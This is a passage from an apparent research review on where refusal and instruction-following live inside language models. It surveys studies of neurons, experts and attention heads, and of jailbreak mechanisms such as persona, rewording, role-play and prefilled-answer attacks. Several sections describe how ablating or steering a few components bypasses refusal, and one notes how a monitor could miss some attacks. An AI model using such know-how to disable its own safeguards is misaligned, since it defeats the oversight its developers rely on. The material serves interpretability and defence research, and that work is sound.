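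Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a context-gated steering vector because it adds a vector with a fixed direction, in an amount that depends on the text. A researcher studying a context switch could therefore look for a neuron that promotes refusal in conversation but is inactive when a tool is present. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

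### The argument over superposition

Cammarata rejects the usual explanation for hard-to-read neurons, which is superposition, where a network gives features overlapping directions because it has more features than dimensions. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

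In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) tested how the sparsity result changes with model size. For 23 open models, it measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of models without experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

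The group also found that the router may explain part of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens they received, and sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method had nearly the same effect. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

Both sides measure average loss on general text, which is a poor guide to refusal because refusals make up a tiny part of such text. A model could stop refusing entirely with hardly any rise in its loss. A set of 286,000 readable neurons is also still far too large to count as a localised mechanism.

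The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without any superposition, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition. For example, two neurons could represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both features, although the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons.

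Even if every neuron has one easily interpreted function, the neurons' output vectors can overlap in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, and all of them write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to each other, so some must overlap. The refusal direction lies in the same stream, so ablating it could disturb the output of neurons that have nothing to do with refusal.

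### Experts

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can record which experts the router selects and look for those it selects more often on harmful requests. *SAFEX* (2025) compares the experts most active on plain harmful requests with those most active on jailbreak versions of the same requests. It classes experts prominent in both sets as detecting harm, and those prominent only on the plain requests as controlling the response. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking 12 control experts, out of 6,144 experts in total, cut refusals of harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. Masking two to five experts in each of three other models lowered refusals by about 20 percentage points.

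The effect is large for only twelve experts, but about three quarters of the refusals survived. The labels are also doubtful, because neither definition excludes experts that are just as active on harmless requests, and the paper reports that routing is similar for harmless and plain harmful requests. Some "control" experts may therefore just be useful for ordinary text. The main masking results include no comparison with equally active experts chosen at random, which would show how much of the drop in refusals comes from general damage to the model.

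Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied the outputs of individual experts in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. They tested each model with no system prompt, with a brief instruction to refuse, and with a longer prompt containing safety guidelines. Experts that the router rarely selects produce few outputs to average, so they made the router send every token to each expert in turn. They computed a refusal direction from each expert's outputs in the usual way, then subtracted the chosen direction while the model responded to 100 other harmful requests.

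A single expert's direction recovered an average of 78% of the effect of a whole layer's direction when the researchers could choose the layer and token position. The average fell to 54% at the location that worked best for the whole layer's direction, so the two kinds of direction evidently do not always work best in the same place.

These percentages overstate how much of the effect was recovered, because they compare the rates of harmful answers without subtracting the answers the model gave before steering. Without a system prompt, OLMoE already answered 64% of the requests, and steering with the whole layer raised this to 90%. By the paper's measure, not steering at all would count as recovering 71% of the effect. If one counts only the increases, the two averages fall to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, a single expert at the fixed location had no effect.

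The team steered with a direction computed from one expert and did not remove the expert, so even 73% doesn't mean that the expert produces 73% of a refusal. Several experts could each yield a direction that works about as well. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that very different refusal vectors act through much the same connections.

Routing was a poor guide to which experts are useful. Marbut and colleagues took directions from experts whose selection rates on harmful and harmless prompts differed by more than a threshold, and compared them with directions from randomly chosen experts below it. The first group did better only in GPT-OSS, where, without a system prompt, its directions led to harmful answers 32% of the time on average, against 12% for the random group. In Mixtral with the brief instruction to refuse, the random group did better, averaging 21% against 4%.

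Counting only the expert that the router ranks first can also exaggerate specialisation. In GPT-OSS, the router picks four of 32 experts for each token, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so many of the apparent safety experts may have ranked first by a very small margin. Marbut and colleagues also suggest that differences in routing may identify experts that detect harm, while steering works best with those that produce the refusal. That would fit the separation found elsewhere between detecting harm and refusing, but their experiments don't test it.

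The system prompt also changed the result. At the fixed location in GPT-OSS, one expert recovered 69% of the layer's effect with no system prompt and 16% with the longer one. The team suggests that refusals learned in training depend on experts, while refusals instructed by the system prompt depend on attention. They did not isolate attention's contribution, so this remains a hypothesis. But how much a component contributes to refusal can evidently depend on the surrounding text, even when the model refuses in both cases.

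### Where to find a behaviour and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the natural assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is where it is located, using a model's recall of facts as the behaviour. A common way to locate a fact is to scramble the model's representation of the subject, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the right answer. Hase and colleagues compared these results with how well they could replace the fact by editing each layer.

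Where a fact seemed to be stored was essentially unrelated to how well an edit there worked. The researchers could overwrite a fact by editing layers where restoring activations gave no sign of it, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the fact's apparent location did. Restoring an activation shows where information passes during one computation, but an edit can change the result at many points along the way.

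A successful edit to a head or an expert shows that refusal can be changed there, but edits in many other places may also change it. For example, further training still changed refusal when Wei's chosen weights were frozen.

### A checklist for claims of localisation

The chosen components need a control group of random ones that match them in number, layer and normal activity. Random heads that are barely active on the test prompts make a poor control, because removing them would do little anyway. The random group should also go through the same selection, so the best of 50 candidates should be compared with the best of 50 random ones. In OLMoE, the best directions from Marbut's routing-selected experts produced harmful answers on 60% to 68% of a small set of prompts, depending on the system prompt. The best random ones reached the same figures.

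Plotting results across a range of intervention strengths helps show whether a component controls refusal. If it does, stronger interventions should gradually change more refusals while the answers remain coherent. An effect that appears only at extreme strength may come from general damage. Refusals, answers and failures to do either should be counted separately. As Huang and colleagues disabled more heads in the older Qwen model, the share of replies in which it apologised for not understanding rose from 0% at 50 heads to 4% at 100 and 46% at 200. Counting only harmful answers would make it look as if the model had recovered some of its safety.

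Testing abilities unrelated to refusal can reveal side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) amplified features that promote refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model resisted jailbreaks better, including multi-turn attacks, but scored lower on several general benchmarks with harmless questions. The researchers suggest that refusal features may be entangled with the model's general abilities. Pushing a feature above its normal activity on every input might also do damage by itself, even if the model normally uses that feature only to refuse.

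Prakash and colleagues later found smaller side effects when they removed features, as did Wollschläger and colleagues when they chose directions that preserve answers to harmless requests, so the side effects depend partly on the method. The measured loss also depends on the test. Zhou and colleagues found little loss after disabling heads, but they used five sets of short questions, which wouldn't show whether the model could still follow a long prompt or judge a borderline request.

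The prompts used to find a component should be separate from those used to test it. Zhou's rise from 4% to 64% comes from choosing a head for each request and testing it on that same request, so their result for a single head across a whole test set is more informative. Marbut and colleagues chose their interventions on one collection of prompts and tested them on another. The test prompts should also differ in more than wording, because a head that matters for plain requests may not matter when the same requests come with a tool description.

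## What a successful jailbreak changes inside the model

A successful jailbreak is a context that stops a refusal without changing the model's weights. Researchers can therefore run a request with and without the attack and see which components behave differently. As with tool calls, the attack might stop the model from recognising the harm or keep that recognition from producing a refusal. It might also strengthen the model's tendency to continue the text until it outweighs the refusal signal. An attack can do more than one of these, as the acrostic attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku did at different points in a single sentence.

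### Whether the model still recognises the harm

Chua and colleagues measured how far successful jailbreak prompts extend along the harm and refusal directions in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that give the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Attacks that reword the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal in place. Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both signals and were close to harmless prompts.

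The model complied with reworded requests even though its refusal direction was active, so activity along that direction is evidently not always enough to cause a refusal. Rewording can also make a request less harmful, in which case a weaker harm signal would be accurate.

Signs of recognition returned as the model wrote its answer. The team built separate directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. On these directions, answers to the persona and rewording attacks resembled ordinary harmful answers, while answers to the code attack gave a weaker signal. However, the answers are themselves harmful, so a direction that responds to harmful text would be active whether or not the model could still act on that signal. The team also measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which biases the readings upward.

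If jailbreaks work by separating recognition of harm from refusal, linking the two should make models harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both the recognition and refusal directions on harmful inputs, and average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its original level in Llama and Qwen. The training also included written refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

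Role-play attacks allow a cleaner comparison, because the harmful request stays visible and unchanged. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format. The difference in means between the two groups gives a harm contrast. If $r$ is this contrast for the plain requests and $\delta$ is the contrast for the same requests inside a role-play prompt, the share that survives is

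$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

For example, if $r = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = (1.5, 2)$, then $\rho = 12.5/25 = 0.5$, so half of the contrast remains.

When the attacks succeeded, the contrast stayed strong at the tokens of the request but weakened at the template tokens just before the answer. At those template tokens, it was weaker when the role-play had turned a refusal into an answer than when the model still refused. The pattern appeared in three model families and with four role-play prompts.

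Part of this result is unavoidable, because role-play instructions that come after the request cannot change the activations on the request's tokens. The drop at the tokens before the answer is more informative. Chowdhury and colleagues tested its effect and found that reversing selected internal changes at those tokens restored refusals.

They also divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that did little alone could have a large effect when the others were present. So there may be no single phrase that switches refusal off, and an experiment that adds one phrase at a time could miss the combination that does.

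### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads behind such changes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They started from the refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through the weights of the earlier heads to find the direction in which each head's output would add to refusal later on. A head's score is how far its output at the end of the prompt extends along that direction. Unlike the score of Huang and colleagues, this score includes an early head's effect through later heads, but it leaves out any effect through the MLPs.

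The team collected scores on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on the same harmful requests inside attacks that succeeded. They then measured how much a head's scores on two of these sets overlap:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the distributions of the scores. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Suppose 10% of a head's scores on refused requests are low, 20% are medium and 70% are high, while under attack 70% are low, 20% are medium and 10% are high. The overlap is 10% + 20% + 10%, or 0.4.

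The team kept only the heads whose overlap between harmful and harmless requests was below 0.5, since these respond differently to the two. They counted one of these heads as stable if its overlap between refused requests and successful attacks was above 0.5. The rest had changed under attack, and the team sorted them by whether their average score fell or rose.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
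| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed under attack | 21 | 20 |
| More active under attack | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, and most of the more active heads were in the middle layers. Yin, Han and Li consider the sorting reliable for cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6. But the number of suppressed heads in Llama-3 rises from 7 to 45 over that range, so these heads look more like one end of a continuum than a distinct kind.

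The team tested whether suppressing these heads is enough to stop a refusal. They took plain harmful requests and pushed the heads' output away from refusal, adding one head at a time. Altering eight heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Altering all of these heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, while altering equal numbers of randomly chosen heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%.

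This is good evidence that changing the activity of a few heads is enough to bypass refusal. Real attacks may not work this way, as Yin, Han and Li acknowledge. They chose the strength of their intervention because weaker ones did little and stronger ones made the text unstable, not because it matched what attacks do. A more direct test would be to restore these heads to their normal activity during an attack and check whether the model refuses again.

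The altered heads may also affect how the model interprets the request. In one published example, when asked for ways around a safety check, the altered model began explaining how to use the check. A fluent answer therefore doesn't show that only refusal has changed.

The sample also limits the findings. About 10,000 attempted attacks yielded only 378 usable pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3, in which the model refused the plain request but the attack succeeded. The suppressed heads therefore reflect the few attacks that worked on these two models, averaged over several types of attack. If persona and rewording attacks have opposite effects, as Chua and colleagues found, the average may not describe either type accurately.

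The team attributes the signs of harm that persist during an attack mainly to the heads that became more active. Suppressing these heads lowered the average activity of later heads by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. But the attacks had already lowered it by 44% and 28% compared with plain harmful requests, so the signal that persists is weaker. The average also uses absolute values, so a head writing strongly against refusal counts as active.

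Yin, Han and Li then divided each head's score among the tokens it attended to. The words of the harmful request contributed about equally to both groups of heads. The attack text added to the request contributed about −1.5 standard deviations to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the more active ones. The signs are opposite partly because of how the team defined the groups, but the result suggests that the difference comes from the attack text and not from the request.

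The more active heads may also be responding to any text that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not the request is harmful. The prompt sets used to sort the heads included no harmless requests inside attack text, so they cannot rule this out. A detector that reads a broader set of heads gives better evidence that information about harm survives. In Qwen-7B, it scored an average of 0.86 out of 1 at identifying harmful prompts across ten test sets, compared with 0.51 for the model's own refusals.

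### Competition between continuing and refusing

Language models learn to continue text long before they learn to refuse, so an attack could succeed by strengthening continuation. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that keeps the same wording but changes its position relative to the boundary between the user's turn and the model's. This is close to a pure change of context.

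The team first ranked heads by copying their activity between the refused and attacked runs. The published description of this step is inconsistent, because the formula gives the highest score to heads whose replacement leaves the refusal unchanged. The team then zeroed each of the ten top-ranked heads during the attack. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if less often.

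Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. On one test set, the attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 16% of the time. Amplifying three safety heads reduced this to 4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64%. This confirms that the two groups influence the attack in opposite directions. It doesn't show that the continuation heads' function is to continue text. Showing that would require testing them on harmless text. The team also generated only 32 tokens per answer, so an answer that began to comply and then refused could count as a successful attack.

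The same procedure, applied to the same attack, selected safety heads that behaved differently in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Deng and colleagues used a test like that of Zhao and colleagues, in which the model judges whether a request is harmful. Zeroing the safety heads cut correct judgements of harmful requests from 89% to 52% in Llama-2 but left them at 97% in Qwen. Amplifying the heads raised the figure to 96% in Llama-2 and cut it to 45% in Qwen. The team infers that Llama-2's safety heads help it recognise harm, while Qwen's help it refuse. As in the original test, though, Qwen's heads may simply promote words like "No".

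The team also used both groups of heads to steer each word of the answer towards safety. In Qwen, this cut attack success on JailbreakBench from 36% to 9%, compared with 30% for random heads. The score on IFEval, which tests whether answers satisfy explicit instructions such as format requirements, fell from 72.5 to 61.6. With random heads it fell to 65.1, so most of the loss probably came from the steering method. A copy of the model trained to imitate the steered answers had an attack success rate of 8% and scored 71.9 on IFEval. A model can therefore become more resistant to this attack and still follow instructions almost as well.

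In another type of attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, this cut refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. The added words come after the prompt, so they cannot have changed the model's recognition of harm at the end of the prompt, and any explanation has to involve what happens during the answer.

Adding the harm direction over the first half of the answer, including the supplied words, restored 42% of refusals, about as many as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it only to words the model had generated restored at most 3%, so the supplied words had to be included. The critical place is therefore early in the response, where "early" refers to token position, not layer.

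The next experiment stopped the early generated tokens from attending to the supplied words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, whereas removing an equal amount of attention from other tokens gave a refusal rate of 1%. In the base model, blocking attention to the supplied words cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while removing attention elsewhere left it at 64%. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, the same block cut harmful content from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% when attention was removed elsewhere.

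A safety switch cannot explain this dependence in a model without safety training. More likely, the model is doing ordinary text continuation, and it continues an answer because the beginning of one is already in its context. Safety training seems to add a smaller effect. When the intervention made the model less likely to continue the answer, the share of the lost probability that moved to refusal words was about eight times higher in the safety-trained model than in the base model.

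However, most of the attack's effect remained, since the model still refused only 24% of the time. This may be partly because the intervention doesn't change the step in which the last supplied word determines the first generated one.

In the same study, replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with an average from harmful prompts restored all the refusals, but so did an average from harmless prompts. This control matters for every experiment that restores refusal, because it shows that interrupting the attack was enough to bring refusal back. The return of refusal was therefore no evidence that the inserted activation carried it. A more careful version of the experiment inserted the average difference between refusing and attacked runs. This restored 74% of refusals on new prompts, while a random direction of the same size restored none.

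Zeroing any single one of the model's 336 heads left its refusals of plain harmful requests intact. This need not conflict with the eight-head result of Yin, Han and Li, who altered several heads at once in other models and pushed the heads' output against refusal instead of removing it. A competing task may also suppress refusal without adversarial wording. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that a multiple-choice format engages heads that select an answer letter, and that ablating those heads partly restores refusal in Llama-3.1-8B.

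### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

A reasoning model's written thinking becomes part of the context for its answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to each token of the thinking. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the thinking. This drop, which they call the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers, and better-aligned models showed little or none of it. Cutting the thinking short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

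To find the cause, the researchers passed each attention head's output at the cliff through the same classifier. A small number of heads pushed the score strongly towards compliance. Ablating 3% of heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Before ablation, two of the models in the study had given harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of requests, depending on the model and test set. The 3% could mean 3% of all heads or 3% of the heads the researchers had identified. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% of all heads would be about 31.

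Unlike the heads that jailbreaks suppress, these heads push the model away from refusing, so removing them makes it safer. They can also affect refusal without a jailbreak, since many of the test prompts were plain harmful requests.

It is unclear what disappears at the cliff, because the classifier may detect harm as well as a coming refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues trained it on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The high score during the thinking could therefore mean that the model represents the request as harmful but has not begun to prepare a refusal, as in the reasoning models that Weng and colleagues studied. If so, the cliff would not show the model switching off a refusal it had already begun to prepare.

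Some of the drop in harmful answers may also come from incoherent text, which the safety measure would count as safe. The researchers tested only small ablations on written answers because larger ones could make the text incoherent, but their main results don't include a comparison with random heads.

The researchers then trained two of the models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, from a collection of about 40,000. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on the full collection lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. Good safety training evidently needs few examples here, but without a comparison to 700 random examples, it is unclear how much choosing them by the size of the drop helped.

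### Whether one mechanism covers different jailbreaks

Averages over many jailbreaks can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore explains one jailbreak at a time. Kumar and Ahuja take a request the model refuses and a successful jailbreak for the same request, then look for a small set of feature changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak too.

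The two prompts usually differ in length, so the method first stretches or shrinks the original to line up their tokens. For each feature at each token, it then estimates how much closer the next-word probabilities would get to the refusal's if the feature took its value from the original prompt. If raising a feature by 1 would reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities by 0.3, and the feature is 2 lower in the jailbreak than in the original, the estimated benefit is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. The method makes the change with the largest estimated benefit, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats.

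The method restored refusal with about six changes on average in Llama-3.1-8B, and about nine in the later layers of the much larger Gemma-3-27B. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. Recalculating after each change and treating tokens separately both improved the results, as one would expect if features interact and matter only at certain positions.

Kumar and Ahuja describe one persona attack on Llama. In a middle layer, two changes were enough to make the model refuse. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template token, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark. The attack therefore seems to have weakened a sign of harm and strengthened a competing, harmless interpretation. In an early layer, it took five changes, most of which weakened features related to harmless text or continuation. The last strengthened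 a feature for harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted this feature.

The smallest set of changes that restores a refusal may not reverse what the attack did. The method searches for any changes that restore the first word of the refusal, which can include changes that merely disrupt the jailbreak. The first word is also an imperfect sign of refusal. The study does not systematically compare the explanations across types of attack, so the need for about six changes doesn't show that different jailbreaks require different changes to restore refusal.

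*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) examines the features that attacks suppress, which attribution graphs leave out. Across five models, restoring a single suppressed feature rarely brought refusal back, which fits Kumar and Ahuja's finding that several changes are usually necessary. Strengthening the features that suppress the others was enough to stop refusals. *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (Das, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that amplifying some features in Gemma-2-2B made answers more harmful, but had much less effect on harmless versions of the same prompts.

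Chua and colleagues' comparison of three types of attack is more direct evidence that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms, because they measured all three in the same model with the same directions. A monitor for suppressed refusal could catch the persona attacks but miss the reworded requests, which left the refusal direction active.

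## Finding the components behind instruction-following

Many jailbreaks consist largely of instructions, such as to play a character or write the answer as code. A successful jailbreak may weaken the model's tendency to refuse or strengthen its tendency to follow the prompt. Telling these two effects apart requires some knowledge of how models follow harmless instructions.

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to write only in English, and a user asks it to translate an email into French without using commas. The model has to represent the task (translating into French), obey a constraint on the form of its answer (no commas), and choose between the user's request for French and the system prompt's demand for English. Models that are good at obeying constraints can still differ greatly in how they settle conflicts. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose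 Sides*, tested eight models on constraints that a program can check, such as whether an answer is in JSON, a format for structured data. Every model obeyed at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted the constraint. When the system prompt and the user made incompatible demands, models followed the system prompt 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

### Obeying a constraint

*Forbidden Facts* (2023) was an early attempt to find the components that make a model obey a constraint. The researchers told Llama 2 chat models to complete a factual sentence truthfully but banned the correct answer, as if asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in while forbidding the word "Paris". The models often answered wrongly as a result. The researchers divided the smallest model into 1,057 components and ranked them by how much each helped suppress the banned word. The top 35 (28 attention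 heads and 7 MLP layers) were enough to produce the suppression, and the two larger models needed 36 and 34.

The components make up a substantial part of the model, since they include seven of its 32 MLP layers, which contain more than a fifth of its neurons. They also worked by a mixture of heuristics, so they hardly amount to a dedicated mechanism for obeying bans.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, looked for directions in the model's activations instead. They define an instruction as a constraint that can apply to many different requests, which separates following it from knowing the answer. For each constraint, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on requests with and without it. One pair was a request for facts about Lionel Messi, with and without a demand for valid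 JSON.

They then added the direction to new requests that didn't mention the constraint, using just enough to raise each request's projection on the direction to the average when the constraint was present. If that average was 6 and a new request had a projection of 2, they would add 4. This avoids pushing an activation further than the written instruction normally does.

When the prompt didn't state the instruction, the four models in the study met format constraints about 10% of the time, partly by accident, since some answers contain no commas anyway. Steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt stated the instruction, the models obeyed it 60% to 90% of the time even without steering, so the steering direction evidently reproduces only part of the written instruction's effect.

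Some of these directions may work by promoting particular characters. The JSON direction makes opening brackets more likely, and after writing one, the model may produce JSON by continuing the pattern. The lowercase direction makes words like "lower" and "lowest" more likely. These words name the constraint, so this direction may represent something more abstract.

In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used sparse-autoencoder features to study instructions to translate, summarise or include a keyword. They found that a direction built from one phrasing of an instruction barely worked for another, so they wrote six versions of each instruction in several languages. They counted how often adding the instruction to one of 800 texts activated each feature. They then steered with the features with the highest counts, adding each at its average activation.

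For translation into French, adding the top feature alone never worked, and neither did adding a feature that responds to text about translation. Results stayed near zero with up to five features, peaked with 15, and declined as the number approached 30. At the peak, about 25% of the answers followed the instruction fully, and about 70% did so at least in part.

He et al. conclude that no single concept can represent an instruction. But adding more features at their average activation also makes the total push stronger, so the improvement may not come only from the number of features. The 70% figure is also generous, given that one published example of partial success is a garbled answer that announces a French translation but stays mostly in English.

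Steering with these features may also imitate the effect of an instruction without involving the parts of the model that normally follow it. Steering worked best in the last layer, where partial success was 64% and no later component can respond to the added features. Partial success fell to 33% one layer earlier, and steering failed in the layers before that. The second-ranked feature promotes words such as "French" and "Paris".

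### Patching weights instead of activations

As with refusal, steering doesn't reveal which parts of the model produce a direction, and patching activations can point to the wrong parts. Suppose early neurons in a tuned model respond to an instruction to use capital letters, and a later head passes their signal on. Copying the head's activation into the base model also copies that signal, so the head looks like the source even if training never changed its weights.

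In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied weights. They compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions, mainly Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters.

They first built an instruction direction from the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction, much as Stolfo and colleagues had done. They kept the direction from the layer where adding it to the base model best restored the behaviour. This was a middle or late layer for all six kinds of instruction they studied.

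They then gave both models the same prompt and measured the cosine $F$ between each model's activation at that layer and the direction. Finally, they replaced the weights of one component $c$ in the base model with the tuned model's weights, left the rest alone, and measured again. The share of the gap that the component closes is

$$E(c) = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{base}}}.$$

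If the cosine is 0.8 in the tuned model, 0.3 in the base model and 0.4 after the replacement, the component closes $0.1/0.5$, or 20%, of the gap. For a neuron, the researchers replaced both the weights that determine when it activates and the weights that determine what it adds to the residual stream. For a head, they replaced only the query and output weights, because in some models several heads share the key and value weights.

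The team also patched activations between the two models, using the same prompt and the same measure. The two methods selected largely different components. For the instruction to write in capitals, patching weights favoured neurons in the early layers, while patching activations favoured heads in the middle layers. Together with tests on the layers after the direction forms, this led Sun and colleagues to describe three stages:

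| Stage | Main components | After ablation | After restoring them in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Early neurons | Abrupt collapse once enough are missing | Strong recovery |
| Routing | Middle-layer heads | Sharp loss from a few heads | Limited recovery |
| Execution | Late neurons | Rapid loss that builds up neuron by neuron | Strong recovery |

The difference between the early neurons and the middle-layer heads fits this account well. A head that passes on a signal is necessary in the tuned model, but restoring it does little in a base model that never produces the signal. The important heads also attended more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model.

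To connect the stages, the team took the 20 heads that scored highest when it patched activations, and searched for the neurons whose changed weights best supported each one. For the capitals instruction, weight patching had directly found an average of 51% of these neurons, and 78% for the best-matching head. Across all six instructions, the average overlap was between 34% and 37% in the three Llama models, and the best head averaged between 54% and 57%. These overlaps are far above chance, since the models have hundreds of thousands of neurons. But both searches tend to select neurons whose weights changed a lot in training, which would produce some overlap by itself.

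Coverage is a more serious limitation, because only six of the 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval, the researchers' source, gave a direction reliable enough to use. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the team mostly relied on an estimate that takes seconds. The estimate and the exact test agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the small model, but on only about half in the two larger ones.

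The results also don't point to a small module for following instructions. Copying the weights of the top 5% of components into the base model recovered a substantial part of the behaviour, but even in the smallest model, 5% of the neurons is more than 11,000. The three stages recur across instructions, but many of the components differ. When the team restored 2,000 early neurons selected for one instruction, this usually helped with that instruction more than with the other five.

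Sun and colleagues also used their scores to merge models, taking each component mainly from the model where it mattered most. Merging a coding model with an instruction-tuned one this way gave an IFEval score of 54.0, compared with 40.3 for plain averaging. The instruction-tuned model alone scored 35.5, so the merger did more than preserve that model's existing ability. The method looks useful, but it is hard to say what the gain implies about the components.

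### Representing the task

People can convey a task to a language model by stating it or by giving examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether models represent the task in the same way in both cases. They averaged each attention head's output over prompts that led to the right answer. They then inserted one head's average at a time into runs with an uninformative prompt and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Summing the averages of the 20 heads that raised it most gives a function vector.

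Adding the vectors built from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without any instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Yet the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared only 4 heads in the Llama-3.1-8B models and 7 in the Llama-3.2-3B models. Chance would give less than one, so the overlap is real, but most of the heads differ. A head that contributes strongly to a task when the prompt gives examples may therefore contribute little when the prompt describes the same task in words. A researcher who monitored only that head could wrongly conclude that changing from examples to an instruction had switched off the model's ability.

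In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked at where a model first represents a stated task. They used pairs of instructions that require different answers to the same query, such as giving the comparative or the opposite of an adjective. They replaced the instruction with one filler token, then copied the activations from the real instruction's last token into that position. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next words. So the instruction's last token already holds a usable summary of the task before the model reaches the query.

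Copying the activations from two layers together often helped more than the sum of what each layer did alone, which the team calls superadditivity. The team's main measure exaggerates this effect because it is 1 divided by the answer's rank. Suppose either layer alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, and both together move it to rank 1. The measure rises by 0.09 for each layer and by 0.99 for the pair, even though the pair's hundredfold improvement in rank is only the two tenfold improvements multiplied together. But the team also found superadditivity in the answer's raw score, which doesn't have this problem.

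A simple linear classifier could identify the task from the same activations with over 98% accuracy, even though the task's effects don't simply add up. Restoring a component can have little effect here because the others are missing, whereas in ablation experiments backup heads can hide a component's importance.

When Sun and colleagues ablated early neurons, the behaviour collapsed abruptly, though no single neuron accounted for it. This suggests that the behaviour similarly depends on groups of neurons. However, their method scores neurons one at a time, and its fast estimate assumes that small changes in weights have proportional effects, so it could rank neurons that matter only in combination too low.

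Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced the strongest attention links from the instruction to the answer. The active heads were similar across tasks in the early layers but differed in the later ones. The team infers that the early summary selects which later pathways the model uses. If so, following instructions normally involves changing which components contribute to an answer. But this part of the study involved no interventions and used only models with 1 billion parameters, so the active heads might correlate with the choice of task without causing it.

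### Choosing between conflicting instructions

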